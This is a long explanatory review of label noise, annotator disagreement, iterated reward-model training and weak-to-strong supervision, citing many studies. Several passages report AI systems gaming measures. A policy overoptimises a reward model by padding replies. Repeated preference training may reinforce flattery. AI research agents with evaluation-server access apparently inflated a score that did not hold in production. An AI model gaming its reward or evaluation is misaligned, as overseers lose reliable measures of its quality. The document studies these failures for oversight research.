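On an item that divides people 60–40, no model can match a randomly chosen person more than 60% of the time, so its error rate on that item is at least 40%. Averaging this minimum over all items gives the lowest error rate any model can reach when scored this way. A team that knew this floor could tell whether its model still had room to improve.

Most items have only about three labels, which is too few to estimate the limit accurately. If experts split 60–40 on an item, three raters will all agree 28% of the time, making the item look perfectly clear. Otherwise they split two to one, which suggests an unavoidable error of one third. The estimated unavoidable error therefore averages 24% instead of 40%, so the model looks further from its limit than it is. Accidental labeling errors have the opposite effect. They make clear items look ambiguous, so a team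 may conclude that a mediocre model has reached its limit.

Inoshita tested how much the estimate of unavoidable error depends on the method, using GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral" by an average of 3.4 people each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, different statistical corrections gave estimates from 26% to 39%. Removing an estimate of annotators' slips lowered the 26% to 20%. Depending on the method, an estimated 38% to 103% of one classifier's errors were unavoidable. An estimate of 38% would justify a lot more work, but 103% is impossible because no model can make fewer errors than the unavoidable minimum.

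The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. To avoid circular results, the checks used one group of annotators to estimate the unavoidable error and another to score the model. A team with three labels per item can't use this method to show that its model has reached this limit. It would do better to collect many more labels on a small random sample and estimate the unavoidable error from those.

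### What a plateau means on each view

When labels are evidence of a fact, a model that levels off at the experts' rate of agreement may be no better than one of them, and a model that exceeds that rate may have copied their mistakes, so the team needs evidence that doesn't come from the same experts. The study of brain recordings recommends judgements from a more diverse group of experts, or data on what later happened to the patients.

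If annotators stand in for the designers, the model should be judged by how well it agrees with labels the designers made themselves. For the ad company, these would come from its policy specialists, whose policy defines the right answer. When the model stops improving against the specialists' labels, the team should check how often the specialists give the same answer when they label the same item twice. If they often change their minds, they have to settle the policy before more labelling can help.

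For community standards, a finished model should predict how opinion is divided rather than resolve the disagreement. The team can stop when the model's predictions of the share of people giving each answer no longer get closer to the shares in a fresh, representative sample. If the team scores the model against single raters instead, the score will level off well below 100% even when the predicted shares are perfect. If the pool of raters is unrepresentative, a plateau shows only that the model has learned their opinions.

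When annotators have authority, predicting their decisions may be the wrong test. On Coyne's account, a panel's decisions count because of who made them. Even if a model could forecast those decisions almost perfectly, the panel would not have decided the new cases. A score that has stopped improving would then be a reason to stop collecting labels on questions the panel has already considered. New kinds of question would still have to go back to the panel, however confident the model is.

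## When do further rounds stop improving a reward model?

Training a policy on a reward model's scores changes the replies that the reward model later judges. If the reward model has stopped improving on the last round's replies, that is therefore weak evidence that another round won't help.

### From comparisons to scores

In each round, the policy writes two replies to each prompt, and annotators mark the better one. The team fits a reward model to those choices and then trains the policy to write higher-scoring replies. The new policy writes the pairs for the next round.

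The standard way to turn choices into scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible.

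A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two replies' scores. Adding ten points to every reply's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. A team therefore can't tell whether the policy has improved by comparing the average score from round two's reward model with the average from round three's.

### Why a fixed stop set misleads

Suppose first-round replies run from 50 to 300 words, and annotators usually prefer the longer ones because they contain more useful detail. The reward model learns to give longer replies higher scores. The policy then writes 900-word replies that are half padding, which annotators dislike.

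A stop set drawn from the first round contains no replies of that kind. Successive reward models would agree on nearly all of its pairs, and they would have high accuracy on a gold set made from the same replies. Agreement and accuracy could both stay flat for the whole project while the reward model misjudged most of what the policy now writes.

A better check is to test the existing reward model on new pairs before refitting it. Annotators choose between pairs of replies from the new policy, and the team measures how often the reward model predicts their choices. If it is right on 75% of held-out pairs from the last round but only 60% of the new ones, another round is probably worthwhile. The new pairs may just be harder, though, because two replies from a better policy can be closer in quality, so the team should also compare how often annotators agree with one another on the two batches.

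### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated the whole loop with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges, and the researchers treated its scores as true quality.

In each of four rounds, the judge compared pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions. The researchers fitted a new reward model to its choices and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's replies to 2,000 other instructions with both the reward model and the judge. They repeated most experiments eight times.

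They plotted the scores against the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the policy's replies have moved from those of the policy it started from. The usual way to limit this movement is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

training reward = score − β × ln(new probability of the reply / original probability)

With β set at 0.0001, the penalty for a divergence of 200 is only 0.02 points on average. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.02 points raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%. The penalty barely restrained the policy, which made overoptimisation easy to induce.

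In the first round, quality collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and the judge's average score fell below zero. In later rounds, the reward model's scores tracked the judge's more closely. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

The researchers also compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with the judge's, which revealed part of the problem that average scores had hidden. Even in the fourth round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had changed enough. Errors among the highest-scoring replies do the most damage, because training makes those replies more common.

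The researchers also tested three choices that any team running several rounds has to make:

| Choice | Options | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which preferences to fit | Newest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Everything pooled |
| Which reward models to use | Newest, or several ways of combining all of them | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Where to start the policy | Original policy, last round's policy, or a blend | Original policy |

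By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the others, so its advantage could have come from its size or its variety. Size probably mattered more, because the fixed-size sample was just as varied and did only slightly better than the newest round alone. Combining reward models helped more when they had 160 million parameters. At that size, using the average or the lowest of their scores did almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

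Policies carried over from one round to the next did worst. Once such a policy had overoptimised, better reward models in later rounds did not fix it, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's replies, which gave later training few different replies to learn from. Blended policies improved steadily, but blending did not fix runs that had overoptimised badly. Restarting from the original policy repeats some computation each round but prevents an early mistake from carrying forward.

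Three rounds is not a general limit. The models were tiny by current standards, and each round added only 1,000 comparisons. The researchers cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's earlier finding that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve, but that work covered a single round.

### Human judges are less consistent

Unlike people, the simulated judge always gives the same answer to the same pair, and its standards don't change between rounds. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that most training methods treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 3–2 split corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points for the preferred response, and training on the majority label alone would push the lead above that.

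Huang and colleagues estimate each annotator's reliability and give less weight in training to pairs that annotators disagree on. The adjustment is mild, since under their formula even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

Random annotator errors also shrink measured gains, as they do in a gold set. If annotators pick the worse reply 25% of the time, a policy that actually wins 54% of comparisons appears to win 52%, and detecting this smaller lead takes about four times as many comparisons.

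Judges' standards can also shift. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) notes that users' preferences may drift towards the habits a model already has. Repeated preference training could then strengthen a trait such as flattery or emotional warmth in every round, and the policy's score would keep rising partly because its judges had changed. A team can detect such a shift by having annotators judge the same fixed set of old pairs in each round and checking whether their answers move in one direction.

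### Repeated collection in practice

Anthropic was the first to use repeated collection in this way, according to Wolf and colleagues. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at the company reported that their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring replies because the data contained too few of them. Newer policies supplied more. The researchers restarted the policy from the same point each time, which was also the safest option in the 2025 simulation. Meta collected preferences over repeated rounds for its Llama 2 models in 2023.

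*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer series of 15 versions of a model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. The team removed pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score those features instead.

Before the public launch, annotators compared each version with the one before it and preferred the new version in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. The reward models consistently predicted larger gains, with win rates of 53.6% to 57.6%. The small gains still added up, and the model's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. A team that required a clear win in every round might have stopped early, since detecting a true win rate of 51% with 80%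 power takes about 19,600 comparisons.

After the launch, the team tested eight more versions, each for seven days on randomly chosen users. It measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them if they used them at all (depth).

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

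On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model scored version 12's reply above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overoptimised on the kind of conversation the reward model was trained on.

They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two figures, as a warning. The next three versions followed this rule and improved engagement again. The threshold is based on a single failure, but the gap between the two sets of conversations is a useful signal for any team, and measuring it doesn't require new labels.

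The gains showed no sign of a plateau after 15 versions, and the second-to-last version brought the largest gain in breadth. But the team also changed its annotation questions, its training algorithm and the product itself, for example by adding image generation, so it wasn't repeating the same cycle. The target was also engagement, which users show by coming back. A false reply can be engaging, so these results don't show that repeated rounds would keep making replies more accurate.

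### Does more preference data keep helping?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The answer with more net votes counted as the better one. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the result depended on what the researchers tested:

| Type of test | Example | Effect of more data |
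|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a fluent answer with a planted error | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Objective | Picking the program that works | Steady improvement in the largest model, little or none in the smallest |
| Subjective | Predicting which reply a chatbot user preferred | Early plateau, sometimes a decline |

On objective tests, whether more labels helped depended on model size. The smallest model did not improve on any test. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. If a small reward model stops improving, a larger model could therefore help where more labels would not.

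The plateau on subjective tests has several possible causes, and reply length explains part of it. Early in training, the models agreed with voters on 82% of pairs when voters chose the longer answer and 57% when they chose the shorter one. The second figure rose slowly with more data, so the models relied less on length, but some of the tests still favoured long replies. However, adjusting for length and formatting did not restore the improvement, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the rest of the plateau.

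Accuracy on held-out StackExchange votes kept rising, so the models were still learning the preferences of StackExchange voters, which evidently differ from those of chatbot users. This doesn't rule out learning taste from more data, since more labels from chatbot users might still have helped.

The best stopping point also varied with the measure. The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 256 replies and had an AI judge rate the result. The largest model did best after 600,000 pairs on one benchmark, but on another, whose instructions ask for concise answers, performance kept improving until about 10 million.

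Forum votes can partly replace human comparisons collected specifically to train a reward model. The table shows the largest model's accuracy after training on three other preference datasets, without and with training on StackExchange first.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing working code | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Choosing correct answers to knowledge questions | 70.2 → 75.0 | 72.4 → 75.1 | 79.0 → 79.3 |
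| Predicting chatbot users' choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

The forum data helped most when the team had few other comparisons. Without that data, increasing the comparisons from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs raised the objective scores by 9 to 12 points and the subjective score by about three. The three datasets also differ in content, so their size may not explain the whole difference.

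Another approach is to aim new labels at the reward model's mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes rounds in which people carefully verify a gold set and a language model labels a larger set. The team trains a reward model on the larger set, tests it on the gold set, and then looks for new pairs like those the model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. A later stage expands the data without further human checking, guided partly by a second reward model trained only on the verified labels, which guards against the first model confirming its own mistakes.

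### Grading every step

In mathematics, a reward model can grade each step of a solution instead of the whole. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps. They found that actively selecting which solutions to label made the labels more useful, but they had trouble when they repeatedly retrained the model that did the selecting.

Because step labels are expensive, many later projects have generated them automatically. A policy continues the solution from a given step several times, and the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right final answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these labels depend on the policy as well as the step. A capable policy may correct a wrong step and still reach the right answer, while a weak one may fail after a correct step.

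Suppose a step is marked correct if any of eight attempts to continue from it succeeds. A policy that recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time will then get that step marked correct in 34% of cases. If it recovers 20% of the time, the figure is 83%. A better policy can therefore produce worse labels for wrong steps, so a team that updates its policy every round also changes its labelling standard.

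Automatic labels from seven policies agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. The researchers then used a language model to identify attempts that succeeded by correcting the step being labeled, and stopped counting these as successes. This raised label accuracy from 66.5% to 69.3% for the policy used in their main experiment.

Next, they trained a reward model on the corrected labels and let it relabel the data over several rounds. Wherever the model's score differed sharply from a label, the score replaced the label. The table shows how well each version of the model found errors in solutions, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often the solution it chose from eight was correct.

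| Method | Finding errors | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Corrected labels | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Corrected labels, then repeated relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |
| Most common answer among the eight, no reward model | – | 75.8% |

The reward model became much better at finding errors, but using it to choose solutions worked no better than taking a vote. Xie and colleagues justify the relabelling by saying that few errors remain after the correction, so when a label and a score sharply disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. In their own comparison, about 31% of the labels were still wrong, but relabelling helped anyway.

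### Wrong answers in the answer key

When a task has a checkable answer, a team can train the policy without a reward model. A program compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. There is no learned score to overoptimise, but when a reference answer is wrong, the program rewards the policy for giving that wrong answer.

Several 2025 studies suggested that the correctness of training answers hardly matters, because models trained entirely on wrong answers did almost as well as models trained on right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form.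 They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests than one trained on right answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Training on randomly chosen answers was even worse and left the model scoring lower than before training. The loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

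Neither a plateau nor a rising reward would have revealed that a model was being trained on wrong answers. Accuracy stopped improving after three passes through the data with both right and wrong answers, and the two models levelled off about nine points apart. The model trained on wrong answers also earned about two and a half times as much reward. Its wrong answers were mistakes that the same model had made earlier, so they were easy for it to reproduce.

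Zhu and Kang then studied human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. They sampled 600 training examples, found mistakes in 372, and corrected them. Five models trained on the original 600 scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected set. They tested the models on a set in which other people had already corrected 32% of the examples. An uncorrected test set with similar mistakes might have hidden much of the loss.

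Changing the training algorithm did not solve the problem. When half the mathematics answers used for training were wrong, models trained with five newer algorithms still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below a model trained with the basic algorithm and correct answers. One of the five was designed for noisy rewards, and the researchers gave it the true error rate. But it treats errors as random, whereas real mistakes depend on the question.

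### Which wrong labels should experts correct first?

Experts can rarely check a whole answer key. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how to spend a checking budget that covers 20% of the problems. The policy attempted each problem several times, and its most common answer served as a provisional label. When trained only on these labels, the policy improved at first and then collapsed, because wrong majority answers became increasingly common. Leaving out the wrong labels prevented the collapse.

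The researchers measured how much each correction would change training. The method they used compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, for example, that answer becomes the provisional label. The value of a correction is the distance between the advantages under the provisional label and the advantages under the true label.

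| The other three attempts | Value of correcting the label |
|---|---|
| All correct | 5.7 |
| Two correct | 5.3 |
| One correct | 4.9 |
| None correct | 2.8 |

If none of the attempts is correct, the true label stops training from reinforcing the wrong answer, but there is no correct attempt to reinforce. If three are correct, the true label makes training reinforce those three instead of the wrong answer.

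Calculating this value requires the true answer, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to predict the value from signals such as the spread and length of the answers. They then trained the policy on the problems that experts had labelled and those whose provisional labels looked reliable, and dropped the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Labels used | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
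|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional labels only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true labels, most divided answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% true labels, highest actual value | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% true labels, highest predicted value, doubtful labels dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

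Correcting a random fifth of the labels barely helped, and the same was true of choosing the problems on which the model's answers were most divided, a form of uncertainty sampling. Even choosing problems by the actual value did not help the smallest model. Much of the full method's advantage probably came from dropping doubtful labels, since the other selection methods also improved when the researchers trained only on the problems with true labels. A team that lacks the resources to correct a suspect label may therefore do better by leaving the problem out.

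All the wrong labels in this study were the policy's own majority answers, so the policy could already produce them. A wrong label from a human annotator may match none of the policy's attempts. Every attempt then earns the same reward and has an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the problem rather than learning a wrong answer. The label would still be worth correcting if some of the attempts were right.

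## What can a model learn from annotators who are often wrong?

Suppose the ad company can hire either of two groups of raters, and raters in both groups are right on 80% of ads. In the first group, the errors are random, so each rater gets a different fifth of the ads wrong. Diet-pill ads make up a fifth of this stream and should all be blocked, but every rater in the second group approves all of them and gets every other ad right.

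The first group labels about four in five ads of every kind correctly. Given enough of these labels, a model that can represent the right rule will learn it, because the errors cancel out as they do in a majority vote. The second group consistently follows a rule that approves diet pill ads. A model trained on its labels learns that rule, and more labels only reinforce it.

| | Random errors | Shared error |
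|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a rater | 80% | 80% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy after very many labels | Near 100% | 80% |
| Model's agreement with new labels from the same raters | Near 80% | Near 100% |

Both groups have the same average accuracy, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The second group is worse to learn from, but its raters always agree, just as perfect raters would. Testing the model on fresh labels from the same raters also makes the second group look better. A team that knew both the accuracy and the agreement rate could work out the problem, because raters who are wrong on a fifth of ads can agree every time only if they share their errors. But measuring accuracy requires trusted answers, which the team may not have.

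### How much random error can a model absorb?

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly chosen labels for every correct one. With 100 added, about 11% of the labels were right, compared with 10% for pure guessing. The best network still classified 91% of the test images correctly.

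Training on mostly wrong labels worked only under two conditions. First, the correct label had to stay more common than any single wrong one. Skewing the errors towards one wrong digit barely changed accuracy until that digit was about as common as the right answer. Second, the dataset had to be large enough. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels (22,000 labels in all) with ten random labels for every correct one, and about 10,000 correct labels (510,000 in all) with 50. With too few labels the network did badly, so a team with very noisy labels could wrongly conclude that the model can't learn the task when the dataset is too small.

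The wrong labels in these experiments sometimes depended on the digit but never on the particular image, so no recognisable group of images was consistently mislabelled. Human errors often do depend on the image. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) compared several kinds of error on digits and found that models were more resistant to uniform noise than to misrecognition and biased slips, which it describes as more typical of manual annotation.

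### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied what happens when the labeller is less capable than the model it trains. They wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems that surpass them, and used a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples. Its labels were weak labels, meaning labels from a source known to be less accurate than the best available. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels.

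Weak-to-strong generalisation is the name for what happens when the student becomes more accurate than its teacher. The researchers measured it as the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (same model trained on correct labels − teacher)

In a small test on photographs, the teacher was right on 56.6% of images, the student on 64.2%, and the same kind of student trained on correct labels on 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the correctly trained student, or 42%, where a perfect copy of the teacher would have recovered none.

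The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | Share recovered by plain training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
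| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, plus stopping at the best moment: 30–40% |

Reward modelling was the weakest case and the one closest to an oversight signal. Burns and colleagues left open why it was weakest. Even the 30–40% depended on using correct labels to decide when to stop training, which a team with only weak labels could not do. Burns and colleagues also never trained a policy on the resulting reward models, so the figures don't measure overoptimisation.

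The proposed explanation for the gains is that a large pretrained model has already learned a good deal about the task, and weak labels mostly indicate which of its abilities to use. The confidence method relies more on this prior learning by mixing the weak label with the student's own answer. If the teacher gives an ad a 30% chance of being safe and the student favours "safe", equal weights would give a training target of (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65 instead of 0.3, so the student could keep its answer despite the teacher's label. The mixing would also reinforce a mistake that the student already made with confidence.

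### Which errors does the student copy?

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues came close to the comparison between the two groups of raters. They used science questions and a simple classifier, and gave the student three kinds of weak label:

- Some came from teachers that used only part of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce every mistake. It ended up hardly better than its teachers.
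- Others were correct labels with a random share flipped, so that they were exactly as accurate as the first kind. The student became much more accurate than the labels it had learned from.
- For the third kind, the researchers took one of the reproducible teachers and added random flips. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this teacher had before the flips, so it removed the random errors and kept the rest.

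When the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions in several language datasets, the student model learned that error much faster than it learned a small model's mistakes. Labelling errors that fall on a recognisable fifth of ads would be at least as easy to learn.

The student also copies the teacher more as training continues. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Agreement with the weak labels is little help in detecting this drop. On the language tasks, using correct labels to choose when to stop recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, while using agreement with the weak labels recovered only about five points more.

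Later theory points to the same danger. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed small image networks and found that when data are abundant, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training but can get worse with further training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the student's main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against excessive training. If training stops only once the student has settled, the student may therefore have already learned the teacher's mistakes.

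### Objections and later results

One objection is that the students in these experiments may already have seen the answers. Pretraining text contains many science questions with correct solutions, so the weak labels only had to bring out what the model had already learned from people. Knowledge beyond human ability would not be available in this way. Burns and colleagues raised this objection themselves and partly addressed it with the test on photographs. The student in that test had learned from images without any classification labels, and it still recovered about half the gap or slightly less. But people can classify photographs, so the test doesn't show what would happen on tasks that nobody can do.

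*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) raises a second, mathematical objection. It shows that, in its framework, training on biased weak labels is not consistent, meaning that the result doesn't approach the right answer as data grow. This is compatible with the gains Burns and colleagues found in 2023, which came from limited training on a finite dataset. They expected a student with unlimited data to imitate its teacher perfectly. The objection is evidence against trying to make up for a weak source of labels by buying more labels from it.

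It is also unclear why the student does better than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student can represent more than the teacher, stronger restrictions during training keep it from fitting every label, or training stops early. The paper then examines a teacher and student of the same simple kind to see whether the student needs any of these advantages. While the explanation remains uncertain, any forecast of how far the effect extends to new tasks is uncertain too.

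In 2024, the research group EleutherAI tried to repeat the result with open models, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with eight billion. It found weak-to-strong generalisation on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. Its attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed. Two rounds of having the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself brought no consistent gain, and neither did dropping the 10% of labels that looked most suspect. The confidence method did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out most of the student's knowledge of these tasks. It also stresses that a team has to verify any success with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

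Several newer methods try to use weak labels more selectively:

- Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model could answer, used the model's own answers there and kept weak labels for the rest. Their method beat the alternatives on three benchmarks.
- *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a student that learns how much weight to give each of several weak models. It usually gave most weight to the best one without being told which that was.
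- *REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability, because ordinary fine-tuning treats every label as equally trustworthy and absorbs the errors of the least expert people.

Such methods need some difference between good and bad labels, and a mistake that every rater makes doesn't provide one. The problem may also grow when new examples differ from the old ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that confidently wrong weak labels can then destabilise training, and that models trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on correct labels.

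Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved how little a team can learn here without trusted labels. Their results apply to a simple class of students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because only in the second can the student reproduce the teachers' largest errors.

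In a second example, two different truths fit all the unlabelled data and every prediction the team can collect. Training a student on the first teacher's labels gives a squared error 3 lower than that teacher's under one truth, and 1 higher under the other. Without trusted labels, no method can guarantee better than even odds of telling which case applies. Disagreements between teachers show how their errors differ, but not the error they share. However, Li and Cai show that the number of trusted labels needed to choose between teachers depends on the number of teachers rather than the size of the student's representation.

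In April 2026, Anthropic reported progress in reward modelling. Two of its researchers had spent a week on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine AI agents then worked a combined 800 hours over five more days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder reported that the agents had access to an evaluation server and, in its headline, that the results vanished in production. Computing the share of the gap recovered requires correct labels, so the agents could search for methods that raised a score unavailable to a team with only weak labels. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now finding measures that such agents can improve without overfitting to them.

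### When should a team switch to better labels?

Most of this research takes the weak labels as given, but a team can also pay more for better ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between weak labels and better ones. Of this research, their study is the most closely related to the question of when to change the kind of label.

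They trained Llama-3 8B, an open model from 2024, on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, with weak labels from a model with half a billion parameters. A good label cost $1 and a weak one 10 cents. These prices are notional, because the researchers have in mind tasks where an expert label costs far more. In their basic method, they trained Llama-3 8B on weak labels first and then on a separate set of good ones. At each stage they held back some labels to decide when to stop training, and they counted those labels toward the budget.

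Averaged over five tasks, the best plan changed with the budget.

| Budget | Best plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $64 | All weak labels | Even 640 weak labels are too few for the model to approach its limit on them |
| About $256 to $512 | A mixture | The model has nearly exhausted the weak labels, but the team can't afford enough good ones alone |
| From about $1,024 | Only good labels | The team can buy enough good labels to train the model nearly to its limit |

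At the start, ten weak labels improve the model more than one good label does. As the model nears the limit of what it can learn from weak labels, each additional ten help less, until one good label helps more. Weak labels are still useful as preparation for training on correct ones. Burns and colleagues found that a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal features with correct labels was 72% accurate. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier was 78% accurate, closing 60% of the gap to a model fully trained on correct labels.

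Mallen and Belrose compared several training methods on three of the tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy within the budget, followed in brackets by the share of labels that were weak.

| Method | $5 | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, then good ones | – | 60% (all) | 70% (all) | 77% (90%) | 82% (30%) | 87% (none) |
| Same, with two worked examples in each prompt | – | 63% (all) | 75% (all) | 77% (90%) | 84% (30%) | 88% (none) |
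| Same as first, with the confidence method | – | 59% (all) | 69% (all) | 76% (90%) | 82% (90%) | 86% (none) |
| Same as first, good labels chosen by uncertainty sampling | – | 60% (all) | 70% (all) | 79% (90%) | 82% (90%) | 87% (none) |
| Examples in the prompt only, no training | 58% (all) | 58% (all) | 58% (all) | 58% (all) | 58% (all) | 58% (all) |

The table's percentages are shares of the labels, not of the money. At $257, a plan with 90% weak labels buys about 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, with about half the money spent on each. The first two rows also have 30% weak labels at $1,025, although using only good labels did best from $1,024 in the five-task results. This conflict is small, because the two averages cover different sets of tasks and 30% of the labels is only about 4% of the money. The confidence and uncertainty-sampling rows are a larger exception, at 90% weak labels,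 so the boundary is probably approximate.

Differences of a point or two between methods are within the margin of error. The clearest gain came from putting worked examples in the prompt, which added five points at $65. Results depended heavily on the quality of the training labels but hardly at all on the quality of these examples. Uncertainty sampling looked most useful when the team could afford only a few good labels, but experts have to wait for the first stage of training to finish.

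The boundaries also depend on the labels and the model. Weak labels from a larger teacher were more effective by themselves, which made the case for a mixture weaker. Changing the price of a weak label made little difference to the overall pattern. To test model size, the researchers used MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate:

- For Llama-3 8B, neither 256 nor 1,024 good labels reliably brought out what the model knew.
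- For the 70-billion-parameter version, the same numbers brought out most of it.
- GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepted, so the researchers never found a budget at which weak labels helped.

Larger models therefore seem to reach the switching point sooner. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, because OpenAI trains and serves GPT-4o-mini differently and may have prepared it unusually well for exam questions. If the trend holds for today's stronger models, a few good labels may be enough on tasks they have already learned.

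The study gives a team whose score has levelled off on weak labels a reason to try better labels before stopping. Suppose the ad company has $100 left, and its raters are the group that approves diet-pill ads. It can buy 1,000 more rater labels, including about 200 that wrongly approve diet-pill ads, or 100 labels from policy specialists, including about 20 that correctly block them. Only the specialists' labels could correct the model on diet pills, and they are most likely to do so if the model trains on them last. The company should choose at least some of the ads for the specialists at random, since uncertainty sampling would probably miss the diet-pill ads.

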